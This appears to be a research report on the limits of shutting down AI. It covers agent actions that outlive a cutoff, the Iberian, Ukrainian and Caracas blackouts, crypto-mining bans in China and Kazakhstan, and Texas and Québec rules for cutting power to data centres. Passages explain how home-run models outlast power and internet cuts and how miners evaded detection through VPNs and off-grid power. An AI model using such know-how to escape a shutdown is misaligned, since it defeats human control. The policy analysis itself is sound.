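A drone with onboard guidance fits the first premise, because its motors are a channel, but not the second, because that channel runs entirely inside the machine. Cutting the link as the drone approaches is too late to stop it. Cutting it before launch can prevent an attack only if the drone still needs the network, for example to receive instructions about where to fly. A person launches most of these drones and chooses the target, so jamming the link before the pilot marks a target could still make many of them miss.

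The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to a drone like this. Its software probably costs too little to develop to meet the bill's threshold, and the drone doesn't use a hosted service that a company could suspend.

#### Orders already placed

If an agent has bought goods, told a broker to sell shares and scheduled a bank transfer for Friday before it is cut off, the seller, the broker and the bank can still carry out its instructions. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping, because halting the agent at any of his six places leaves them untouched. Even cutting the agent's power doesn't reverse the share sale, and it may destroy the records of what the agent did.

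Cutting the network can make this case worse, because the owner needs a connection to cancel the transfer or call back the order. If the bank is inside the disconnected area, the transfer may stall along with other payments. If the bank is outside it, the money will leave on Friday, and the owner will need to find a working telephone.

Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where workers follow a set sequence because an abrupt halt can cause an accident. For an agent, a sensible sequence would be to stop it from issuing new instructions, list the ones it has already sent, cancel those still pending, and only then cut its connection. None of the laws he examined sets out such a sequence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to notify its users and preserve its records, but it has no provision for cancelling actions the system has already started.

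## Regional power cuts in Iberia, Ukraine and Venezuela

A home computer can keep running an AI model through an internet shutdown, but not through a power cut once any battery is empty. No government is known to have cut off a region's electricity to stop AI. The closest evidence comes from power cuts with other causes: the accident that blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Russia's long campaign against Ukraine's grid, and the outage in Caracas on 3 January 2026, when United States forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

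### Iberia, hour by hour

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain caused generators to disconnect themselves. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off all the power the Spanish and Portuguese grids were supplying, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade website Digital Substation. The investigators' briefing, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years.

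Most large power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout a grid must get it from a neighbouring grid or from the few stations that can start without outside power. The grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that power from France restored Spain's first substation after ten minutes, but restoring the rest of the grid took until four the next morning. Portugal's grid was restored at 00:22, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. A government that deliberately shut down a whole national grid would probably also need many hours to restore it.

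The table combines times from Red Eléctrica, phone network measurements from Kehoe's *How Spain’s Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (2025), and a figure for 22:55 from *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services. Kehoe works for Ookla, which measures connection speeds, and used background signal scans to estimate how many phone users had no service.

| Time in Spain | What happened |
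|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid fails |
| By 13:00 | The first mobile masts go off, mostly small ones with little or no battery |
| About 14:30 | Some 12% of customers of the worst-hit phone company have no signal |
| 16:30 to 20:30 | Batteries at the large masts run out |
| 21:00 to 22:00 | More than half of phone users have no signal across many regions |
| 22:55 | 55% of the power supply is back |
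| 04:00 | The whole high-voltage grid is live |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of demand is back |

Home internet failed before the mobile networks did, because household routers need mains power. In Portugal, this pushed people onto the mobile networks just as the phone companies were trying to save power (Kehoe, 2025, *From Vulnerability to Resilience*). The companies switched off 5G first because its radios use the most electricity. How long each network lasted after that depended mainly on the company's batteries. At the worst point, about 16% of MEO's customers had no signal, compared with almost 70% of Vodafone's. At DIGI, a newer company with a smaller network, more than 90% of customers lost service within four hours and went without it for over a day, longer than the power cut lasted.

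Data centres in Spain and Portugal mostly kept running during the blackout. *When the Lights Went Out* (Hohlfeld) examines four of the largest internet exchange points in the two countries. Their traffic dropped by 33% to 70% within minutes, then settled at about its usual night-time level. Batteries and diesel generators kept the equipment on, but many of its usual users had lost their connections. Hours later, the generators at one large data centre began to fail, which disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout had.

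A cloud AI service hosted in Spain would therefore probably have kept serving customers in other countries, though some would have had trouble reaching it. In Morocco, which did not lose power, popular websites took over 20% longer to load because much of the country's foreign traffic passes through Spain.

Payments failed when shops lost power and connections. Card systems went offline and cash machines stopped working, according to Asia Insurance Post. In *28A*, Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025) found from data at the bank BBVA that digital payments fell by 44% and cash withdrawals by 25% in the affected areas. The drop was brief, and by 30 April card spending was 37% above its usual level.

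### How long backup power lasts

The laptop from the earlier estimates, drawing 60 watts, runs a model for about 100 minutes on its battery. A desktop stops as soon as the power fails unless it has a backup battery. Kehoe infers from the waves of failure in Spain that mobile masts had batteries that lasted about two, four or six hours.

Data centres run on batteries only until their diesel generators start, and after that they can run for as long as they have fuel. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen et al., 2026), a study of how Europe's internet depends on its power grid, reports that the industry's usual standard requires enough fuel for 12 hours at full design load. Spain's grid was down for almost 16 hours, so a facility with only the minimum, running at full load, would have shut down about four hours before power returned unless it received more fuel. A facility only half full of servers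 would have used less fuel and lasted longer.

For a home generator, the running time follows from the fuel:

**hours = litres of fuel × kilowatt-hours per litre ÷ kilowatts drawn**

A small camping generator produces very roughly one kilowatt-hour per litre of petrol. A 20-litre can would run a 60-watt laptop for about 330 hours, or two weeks, and a 400-watt desktop for 50 hours. The laptop's owner would need to run the generator for an hour or two a day and store the power in a battery, because running it all day for one laptop wastes most of the fuel. Petrol pumps also need electricity, so in a wide blackout people may have only the petrol they had already stored.

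Spain's government is trying to keep phone networks running longer during blackouts. Its draft decree would require the most important telecoms sites to run for 24 hours without the grid, an intermediate group for 12, and the rest for four, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service's *The Government submits to public hearing the royal decree* (2025). Mobile networks would have to cover 85% of the population for those four hours. By June 2026 the coverage requirement had fallen to 75%, at an estimated cost of €51–73 million, according to El Español's *El Gobierno aprobará antes de fin de año el decreto* (2026). El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026) reported that the decree was close to cabinet approval in late October. Longer backup also means that a deliberate power cut would take longer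 to disconnect an AI agent that works over a phone connection.

### Why most rooftop solar goes off too

The blackout began in the early afternoon, when solar panels produce a lot of power, but most homes with panels would have lost electricity along with their neighbours. An ordinary inverter, which converts the panels' output for household use, measures the grid's voltage and frequency and adjusts its own output to match. When the grid fails, the inverter has no voltage or frequency to match, so it stops supplying power.

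Safety rules also require it to switch off. If a house kept feeding power into a dead street cable, it could electrocute a repair worker, and its current might be out of step with the grid's when the supply returned. Engineers call this protection *anti-islanding*, where an island is a part of the network that stays live after it is cut off from the rest.

A house with solar panels can keep its power during a blackout if it has a switch that disconnects it from the grid and an inverter that can set its own voltage and frequency. It usually needs a battery as well, because supply has to match the household's use at every moment and a passing cloud can cut the panels' output sharply. The number of solar roofs in a country is therefore a poor guide to how many computers could keep running through a blackout. A small off-grid kit with one panel and a battery, which could power a laptop indefinitely,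 would keep working because it never connects to the grid.

In Spain, some small solar systems probably shut down shortly before the grid did. One inverter manufacturer told the investigators that rising voltage had tripped small generators, including household panels. The homes then drew more power from the grid, which reduced the load on high-voltage lines in some areas and pushed the voltage up further.

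### What the Iberian blackout cost

Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight died from fumes or fires linked to substitute sources of heat, light or power, such as generators and candles.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates less direct deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected without the blackout, using the best of the statistical models trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 or over made up more than half of these excess deaths. Portugal had no clear increase.

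A team at Spain's national epidemiology centre had already estimated a similar number from the country's official monitoring system. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Of 162 spring days in six years, eleven had a higher three-day excess, so ordinary variation could produce a rise of this size.

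The two teams used much the same death records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Over a full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths, possibly because some of the people who died were very frail and would have died within days anyway. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and probably caused more deaths than the official count, but the number is very uncertain.

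The weather was mild that day. In Texas in February 2021, a winter storm left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power in freezing temperatures, some of them for days. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to the cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 more deaths than expected in the worst week, with a range of roughly 430 to 980. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the power cuts from other storm deaths, but losing heating in a freeze is clearly much more dangerous than losing lights on a warm afternoon.

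Estimates of Spain's economic loss differ by a factor of four. Two days after the blackout, Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reported an estimate of €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output, from the employers' association CEOE. On the same day, the economy minister gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million, half of it from lost consumer spending, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The bank CaixaBank later estimated nearly €400 million, as The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025) reported. Its customers' card data showed that household spending fell by 34% on the day and that people made up over half of the loss within two days. The earlier estimates came too soon to include this recovery, although card data would miss some industrial damage, such as the damage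 to ovens and refineries that CEOE mentioned.

Even CaixaBank's estimate of the one-day loss is about 0.025% of Spain's annual output. Relative to the size of each economy, that is more than twice the daily cost of Iran's internet shutdowns, if that cost is $41 million.

Very little of this loss would have come from stopping AI. If 10,000 people in Spain had been running models on 60-watt laptops at 12:33, they would have drawn 0.6 megawatts in total. The blackout cut off about 43,000 times as much power.

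### Ukraine's repeated cuts

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations since 2022, and engineers have repeatedly repaired them. In January 2026 the European Commission announced that it was sending 447 generators, worth €3.7 million, to help more than a million Ukrainians who had no electricity, heating or water in freezing weather (To Vima, *Ουκρανία*, 2026). Hospitals and shelters had priority. Heating and water fail along with electricity because both depend on electric pumps.

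The attacks grew heavier in the autumn. On 3 November, the grid operator Ukrenergo reported more than 20 strikes on energy sites in 24 hours, according to UA.News' *Today, the Russians carried out the largest-scale attack on the energy sector* (2026). The Insider's *За неделю с 9 по 15 ноября в регионах Украины зафиксировано* (2026) counted at least 209 outages in 18 regions and Kyiv from 9 to 15 November. The true number is probably higher, because few local power companies publish detailed figures.

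Ukrainians lose power both from strikes and from scheduled cuts. After a strike, the area served by the damaged equipment has no power until crews repair it. Around Kyiv, it took four days to reconnect 203,000 families during the week of The Insider's count. The grid operator also switches off groups of customers in turn, so that the remaining power stations can supply everyone else without the grid collapsing. Scheduled cuts applied in most regions on 11 November, along with limits on industrial power use (UA.News' *Russia has attacked energy infrastructure, causing power outages in eight regions* (2026)).

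UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026) reports that DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households in November, the most in any month of the war. Nearly 4 million of these were in the Odesa region, which had about 2.4 million inhabitants before the invasion, so DTEK must be counting the same homes each time it reconnects them.

Scheduled cuts mostly restrict when a computer can run. If a home loses power for four hours three times a day, a desktop can still run for 12 hours a day, and a laptop that lasts 100 minutes on battery during each cut can run for about 17. If repairs take days, a laptop without a generator or solar panel would be off for most of that time.

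### What went dark in Caracas

President Trump attributed the blackout in Caracas to "a certain expertise that we have". According to IT-Online, General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, confirmed that Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had taken part. *Layered Ambiguity*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, calls these statements vague about what the hackers did.

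Unnamed officials later told the New York Times that a cyberattack had caused the outage. According to Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, the newspaper reported that most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where the forces seized Maduro lost it for three days, or 36 hours in another version of the report. The head of the industrial security company Dragos told SecurityWeek that a cyberattack could have caused the outage, though that doesn't establish that one did.

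Venezuela's state power company, Corpoelec, blamed the blackout on a military attack that severely damaged two substations, in a statement quoted by Airwars (2026), a group that tracks harm to civilians. CyberScoop (2026) found evidence of physical damage to at least three substations. But a former Air Force cyber officer told Axios (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026) that several substations were working again within two hours, which would be unlikely if they had been bombed.

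These accounts are compatible if the United States switched off some substations remotely and damaged others. That would explain why the outage was short across much of the city and long near the base, but neither government has published enough to confirm it. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured a loss of internet service only in parts of Caracas, matching the power cuts. The evidence therefore does not support the claim by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, that US forces shut down all power and internet access in the capital.

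Of the three cases, Caracas came closest to a targeted cutoff, and it still affected whole neighbourhoods. Targeting the high-voltage grid could affect a much larger area. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated the loss of the 5% most central substations in Europe and counted the affected *exchange presences* (one presence is one internet exchange in one building). The loss directly cut power to only 0.1% of them, but the share rose to between 9% and 52% once the grid split into separate islands, some of which could not balance supply and demand.

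### Computing after an hour, a day and a month

Nobody measured how many computers stopped in these outages. The table is inferred from how long the power was off and how long each kind of backup lasts. It covers only computers inside the affected area, since data centres elsewhere kept running.

| Case | After an hour | After a day | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia, as it happened | Desktops off; laptops running a model more than half drained; data centres on diesel | Almost everything running again | Nothing still off |
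| Iberia, if the grid had stayed down | The same | Nearly all laptops flat; data centres off unless they had extra fuel or deliveries | Only machines with solar, or with steady fuel |
| Ukraine, scheduled cuts | Desktops off in the groups without power | About half of desktop time lost, and under a third of laptop time | The same, with longer gaps after strikes |
| Caracas, most of the city | Running again after a few minutes | Nothing still off | Nothing still off |
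| Caracas, near the base | Desktops off; laptops on battery | Nearly all off without a generator | Nothing still off |

The Iberian blackout stopped home desktops in the first second and left most data centres running. This is nearly the reverse of what someone trying to halt AI would want, because a government can order a data centre's operator to shut it down, and in some places the grid operator can disconnect it separately.

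If the power had stayed off for a month, data centres would have needed regular deliveries of diesel, which hospitals, water pumps and phone masts would also have needed. A person running a model day and night on a 60-watt laptop would have needed about 43 litres of petrol for the month, or a solar panel and a battery.

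## Power and internet cutoffs against cryptocurrency miners

Some governments have cut off electricity to cryptocurrency miners, who run specialised computers around the clock to earn new coins. Mining is the best-documented case of governments trying to stop computation spread across many owners. In 2021 China ordered its power companies to disconnect miners. In January 2022 Kazakhstan unintentionally stopped many miners when it shut down the internet during protests.

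### What miners compute

A Bitcoin miner collects recent transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a formula that turns any data into a long, unpredictable number called a *hash*. If the hash is below a target, the miner may add the block to Bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins as a reward. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. No known method is faster than trial and error, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its *hash rate*, the number of hashes its machines compute per second.

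Bitcoin's software changes the target about every two weeks to keep blocks roughly ten minutes apart. The current *difficulty*, which measures how strict the target is, and the time of every block are public, so anyone can estimate the hash rate of all the world's miners together:

**hashes per second = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds between blocks**

For example, a difficulty of 131 trillion and one block every 600 seconds imply about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is a billion billion hashes. If a government disconnects a tenth of the world's mining, blocks take about a tenth longer to arrive and the estimated hash rate falls.

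The estimate is noisy over short periods because miners find blocks at random times. They find about 144 a day, so an estimate from a single day is typically off by about 8%. Mining *pools*, groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards, can measure their own members' hash rate much faster, and most reports from the first hours of a cutoff use their figures.

### China's power cutoffs of 2021

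China had more than 75% of the world's hash rate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge University figures reported by Fortune (2021). Two disruptions that spring showed how much the world's mining depended on a few Chinese provinces. In April, a flood closed the coal mine that supplied Bitcoin miners in Xinjiang, and the world hash rate fell by a third overnight (Tully, 2022, *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery*). In May, public demand for electricity surged in Sichuan, and the grid temporarily limited supply to miners and other heavy users. The world hash rate fell by nearly 20% in a week (The Block, 2021, *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap*).

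The ban followed within weeks. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan acted against miners first, according to FXStreet's *Bitcoin hashrate suffers massive drop as China continues to crack down* (2021). On Friday 18 June, Sichuan's development commission and energy bureau told the province's power companies to stop supplying miners by Sunday (DSHR's Blog (2021)). Their notice named 26 mining companies and ordered local governments to search for others in a "dragnet-style" investigation (Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021)). One blockchain executive had hoped the authorities would spare Sichuan, because its dams produce more electricity than it can use in the rainy season (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*).

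Three of the five largest pools lost 10% to 22% of their hash rate soon after the order took effect, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge*. The world's total hash rate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, which the centre describes as almost its level before the ban.

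Those two numbers imply a fall of about 70%, but around half is more plausible. If China had 46% of the world's mining in April, disconnecting every Chinese miner would have cut the total by only about 46%. Both figures also look like single-day readings, and the lowest day in a noisy series is usually low partly because miners were unlucky.

The power companies could disconnect mines individually, so the ban did not black out the neighbours as a regional power cut would have. It mainly hurt miners and people who owned bitcoin, whose price dropped by more than 10% on the Monday after the Sichuan order (DW). The ban may also have harmed the climate. Cambridge's researchers cite a study that found it had increased Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Tully reports that Kazakhstan, where many of the miners went, emitted about 1,500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of coal power, compared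 with about 1,000 in China.

### How Cambridge's map locates miners

The total hash rate doesn't show where miners are, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's mining map estimates their locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to their pools, as the centre's *Methodology* explains. Each participating pool works out how much of its hash rate comes from each country and sends the centre only those totals. The researchers combine the totals and assume that the rest of the world's miners are distributed in the same way. Only three or four pools took part at any time, and together they had between 32% and 38% of the world's hash rate.

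The map can be wrong because the participating pools are not a random sample. Most of them once had their headquarters in China, which may have inflated China's share in early versions. Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a VPN or another intermediary server. For example, the map attributed 3% of world mining to Germany and 2% to Ireland in January 2022, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country.

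Miners normally have a reason to connect through a nearby server, because those who hear about new blocks late waste work and lose income. The researchers therefore think hidden locations usually distort the map only moderately. After a ban, though, miners have more to fear from the police than from a slow connection, so the map is least reliable just after a government has acted, when people most want to know whether the action worked.

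### How much mining came back to China

After the ban, China's recorded share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero, then returned to over a fifth in a single month. When Cambridge published the zero figure in October 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China.

| Date | China's estimated share of world hash rate | Estimate by |
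|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Over 75% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The September rebound was almost certainly too fast to be real. The researchers point out that miners would have needed longer to find or build hidden sites on that scale. In their figures, China gained 30 EH/s from August to September, but the world total implied by the published shares rose by only about 16 EH/s, from 121 to 137. The other 14 EH/s or so must have come out of other countries' recorded totals. Most of it was probably Chinese mining that had been running all summer behind foreign addresses. The researchers believe the miners grew more confident and switched back to servers in China.

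The recorded share therefore combines two effects of the ban. The ban stopped a lot of mining. The fall in the world total confirms this, because miners who only hid their location with a VPN would still have counted toward that total. The ban also pushed an unknown number of miners into hiding, where they used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. The mining that stopped in China resumed elsewhere as owners shipped their machines abroad. The United States' recorded hash rate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s the following January.

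The later estimates come from Hashrate Index, part of Luxor, a company that sells services and equipment to miners. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines data from pools, sales of mining machines and use of mining software. Its figures are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) relies on a survey of miners, which people breaking Chinese law would have had little reason to answer.

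*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's hashrate at about 115 EH/s in June 2026, behind only the United States and Russia. The whole world had about 121 EH/s in August 2021. Part of the growth since then comes from better chips, which compute more hashes with the same electricity. Assuming the average machine in China uses 20 to 30 joules per trillion hashes, the country's miners draw 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. Five years after the ban, the authorities had still not stopped mining on that scale.

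Nobody has good data on where in China the mining happens. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that several people in the mining equipment trade pointed to Xinjiang. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some provinces. Enforcement has continued in Xinjiang, and Philpot thinks this explains why China's hash rate was 8% lower than a year before.

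### Kazakhstan's internet shutdown of January 2022

Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's hash rate by August 2021, second only to the United States, partly because miners moved there from China. Miners used so much electricity that cities suffered rolling blackouts. In October the government said it would ration power to licensed mines and strictly limit how much new ones could use.

Then protests broke out over fuel prices. Mobile internet service deteriorated on the afternoon of 4 January, UTC (Cloudflare 2022), and a near-total national shutdown began the next day (Internet Society, *National shutdown*, 2022). The government seems to have been trying to disrupt the opposition's communications, so this time the harm to miners was incidental.

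Within a few hours of the shutdown, an analyst at The Block estimated that 12% of the world's hash rate had disappeared. By midday UTC on 6 January, the hash rate of the major pools was about 14% below its level late on 4 January, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer, *Bitcoin network power drops as Kazakhstan shutdown hits crypto miners*. If Kazakhstan still had 18% of world mining, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the country's mining had stopped.

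The mines still had electricity, but they stopped because miners need the network to earn money. Each new block builds on the one before, so after about ten minutes an isolated miner is working on an outdated block. Even a winning hash earns nothing until other computers receive it. Jaran Mellerud of the firm Arcane Research said that miners could in theory continue without the internet but that in practice they should all have switched off (bne IntelliNews).

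The shutdown lasted about a week, but the mines seem to have recovered quickly. If all of them had stopped for seven days, the country's average hash rate for January would have fallen by about 23%. Cambridge's January figure, 24.8 EH/s, was only 9% below the October peak, so either many mines were back within days or others had expanded.

The power restrictions lasted longer than the internet shutdown, which interrupted mining only briefly. After the electricity shortages, the government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered mines. Later rules kept rationing miners' electricity and made them sell coins through the state-backed financial centre in Astana. By June 2026 Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s, less than 2% of the world's hash rate, and had fallen out of the top ten. Years of costly and unreliable electricity did more than the shutdown to shrink the industry, although the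 low bitcoin price also contributed. In 2026 the government changed course and signed a decree giving miners tax exemptions.

The causes are harder to separate in Iran, where the hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026. Philpot blames damage to the grid and emergency power cuts, and doesn't mention the government's 88-day internet shutdown, which began at the same time. But the hash rate was still near 2 EH/s in June, after public access had returned, which fits his explanation better than the shutdown. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but its estimated hash rate rose by 20% that quarter. A contributor whom Philpot quotes says the state runs most of the country's mines and directs the ban at private miners.

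### Finding computers by their electricity use

The Sichuan notice required power companies to look for miners among their customers. Electricity records can help identify them because mining uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, whereas most households and offices use more at some hours than at others. A mining machine typically draws about 3.5 kilowatts day and night, nearly nine times the average draw of a home that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year. A 10-megawatt site draws as much as 25,000 such homes.

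Cold stores, pumping stations and ordinary data centres also have flat loads, so officials still have to visit a site to confirm that somebody is mining there. The records also leave out anyone who generates their own electricity, which is one of the main ways Chinese miners avoid detection, according to the Cambridge centre.

This method would find large AI sites but not home users. Running a model for two hours a day adds about 1% to a household's electricity consumption on a 60-watt laptop and about 8% on a gaming desktop drawing 400 watts. Even the larger increase is no more than a change in the weather might cause.

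### Which AI uses resemble mining

Commercial AI data centres resemble mines most closely, and some mining companies are converting their sites into them. The costs in the table come from Frances (2026), a *Bitcoin News Today* summary of a report by the investment firm CoinShares.

| | Mining farm | AI data centre | Home computer running a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Kilowatts to many megawatts | Often hundreds of megawatts | Tens to hundreds of watts |
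| Hours | Day and night, but can pause | Day and night, nearly without a break | Whenever the owner has a question |
| Network | Needs it to earn | Needs it to serve customers | Doesn't need it |
| Income | New coins | Customers' payments | Usually none |
| Cost to build, per megawatt | $0.7–1 million | $8–15 million | None if the owner already has the computer |

A power cut would probably work better against a large AI site than against a mine. Miners can put cheap machines wherever there is spare electricity and switch them off when it runs short, but customers expect AI services to work all the time. Owners of AI sites also have more to lose by operating illegally, because they have spent around ten times as much per megawatt. A cutoff would be politically harder too, since businesses depend on AI services, while almost nobody but the owner notices when a mine stops.

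Some decentralized AI also resembles mining. If a network pays people to let strangers run models on their graphics cards, participants must stay online to earn, and an internet shutdown would cut them off as it did Kazakhstan's miners. The same applies to a group that trains a model jointly over the internet and to an operator who rents servers to run agents for profit. A shutdown in one country would leave participants elsewhere running, as it did with Bitcoin. The work could also move abroad faster than mining did, because a model can be copied as a file, whereas Chinese miners had to ship their machines overseas.

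Running AI models at home has little in common with mining. Miners lose income when the power or internet is cut, while someone running a model on a laptop loses none and can wait for service to return. Profitable Bitcoin mining also requires chips that do nothing else, so inspectors who find a room full of them know it is used for mining. Graphics cards and laptops can run AI models, but people also buy them for many other reasons.

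Higher electricity prices also affect miners much more than people who run AI models on a laptop. Philpot reports that miners earned a little over $30 a day for each quadrillion hashes per second in mid-2026. A modern machine that computes a fifth of that on 3.5 kilowatts earns about $6 a day and uses 84 kilowatt-hours, so it loses money once electricity costs more than about 7.4 cents a kilowatt-hour. A special tariff, such as the one the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec charges miners, can therefore reduce mining without disconnecting anyone. Even at $2 a kilowatt-hour, generating a million tokens on the laptop would cost only $1.67 in electricity.

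A government that cut off AI users would also have trouble measuring the result. Bitcoin's public record shows when mining falls sharply anywhere in the world, though not always why. Low bitcoin prices helped cut the hash rate by about 12% between December 2025 and mid-2026, nearly as much as Kazakhstan's shutdown did. AI has no such public record, so officials could count the data centres they had closed but not the copies of models still running in people's homes.

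## Rules for disconnecting data centres from the grid

Officials can easily find a large data centre, though they can't find most of the people who run AI models at home. It occupies a big plot near high-voltage lines, its operator has a contract with the local utility, and a meter records its power use. The grid operator usually has to study how it would affect other grid users before connecting it. Texas law generally counts a new customer as large if it needs at least 75 megawatts, enough to run 1.25 million of the 60-watt laptops in the earlier estimates.

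This makes the grid connection of a large data centre a chokepoint. The utility can disconnect one site without cutting power to its neighbours, as China's power companies did with cryptocurrency mines. Since 2025, American states and grid operators have been writing rules for such cuts because they fear that data centres will need more power than the grid can supply.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

During the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, ordered utilities to cut off about 20,000 megawatts of demand at the worst point to protect the system, according to a later inquiry by federal regulators and the power industry's reliability body. Cutting that much demand from data centres alone would mean disconnecting about 267 sites of 75 megawatts each.

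The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) provides three ways to reduce the demand of large customers in a shortage.

The forced cut applies when ERCOT runs so short of power that it orders *firm load shed*, which means cutting off customers who never agreed to interruptions. A utility that serves a customer directly from high-voltage transmission lines must have a plan for cutting that customer off during load shed, and must install the necessary equipment before connecting the customer. The law sets no minimum size and no notice period for this cut, but the utility must consult the customer where feasible. The rule covers only customers connected after 31 December 2025, and exempts certain critical industrial plants and natural gas facilities.

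ERCOT can also act before a shortage gets that bad. Operators of new sites above 75 megawatts must disclose any backup generators that could supply at least half of the site's demand. Once ERCOT has used almost all the help it can buy on the market, it can direct the utility to make those sites run their generators or reduce their electricity use. ERCOT must give "reasonable notice", which the law does not define.

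The third method is a voluntary service in which ERCOT pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to reduce their electricity use in an emergency. Sites get at least 24 hours' notice and keep their use reduced until the emergency ends or they can safely raise it again. Customers who already reduce their use when wholesale prices rise can't take part, presumably because ERCOT would be paying them for something they do anyway.

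### How Texas has applied the law

The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's utilities, had to write the detailed rules. It adopted the standards for connecting large customers in September 2026, after dropping a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). In July it had approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the site cuts its power use quickly in grid emergencies. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that other sites with their own power supply may get similar terms.

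Governor Greg Abbott then held up new connections by ordering an audit on 3 August of data centres seeking to join the grid. The same day, ERCOT stopped approving the switch-on of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted this pause. In August, more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, were asking for a total of 474 gigawatts, around five times the Texas grid's record demand. The commission's chair expects that much of the requested demand will never arrive.

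The Texas law on forced power cuts probably covers only a few of the state's largest sites so far, because it excludes sites connected before 2026 and ERCOT has held back new ones since August. A utility can physically disconnect an older site too, but the law doesn't require it to prepare for that. ERCOT's pause on new connections has probably affected AI companies more than the authority to cut their electricity has, but only by delaying data centres that aren't running yet.

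Cutting off many sites at once would also be risky for other electricity users. If several gigawatts of data centres suddenly stopped drawing power, the voltage could rise and set off a cascade of generator disconnections like the one in Spain in 2025. In July 2026 Texas approved rules for data centres to "ride through" brief disturbances so that they don't all disconnect at once (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). Anyone ordering a statewide shutdown of AI sites would have to stagger it.

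### Interruptible power in Québec and the rest of the United States

Hydro-Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners applies to businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of mining equipment, compared with a threshold of 75 megawatts in Texas. With two hours' notice, the utility can make a miner cut its demand to 5% of its recent peak, which would mean switching off nearly all its machines. It can do this for up to 300 hours a year, or about 3.4% of the time, so miners can still operate for most of the year.

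Hydro-Québec's tariff also depends on what the computers are used for. The utility has a separate connection procedure for cryptocurrency miners, and a customer who asks for power for another purpose faces different connection costs if the utility discovers mining within five years. American rules for large customers mostly depend on how much power the customer uses.

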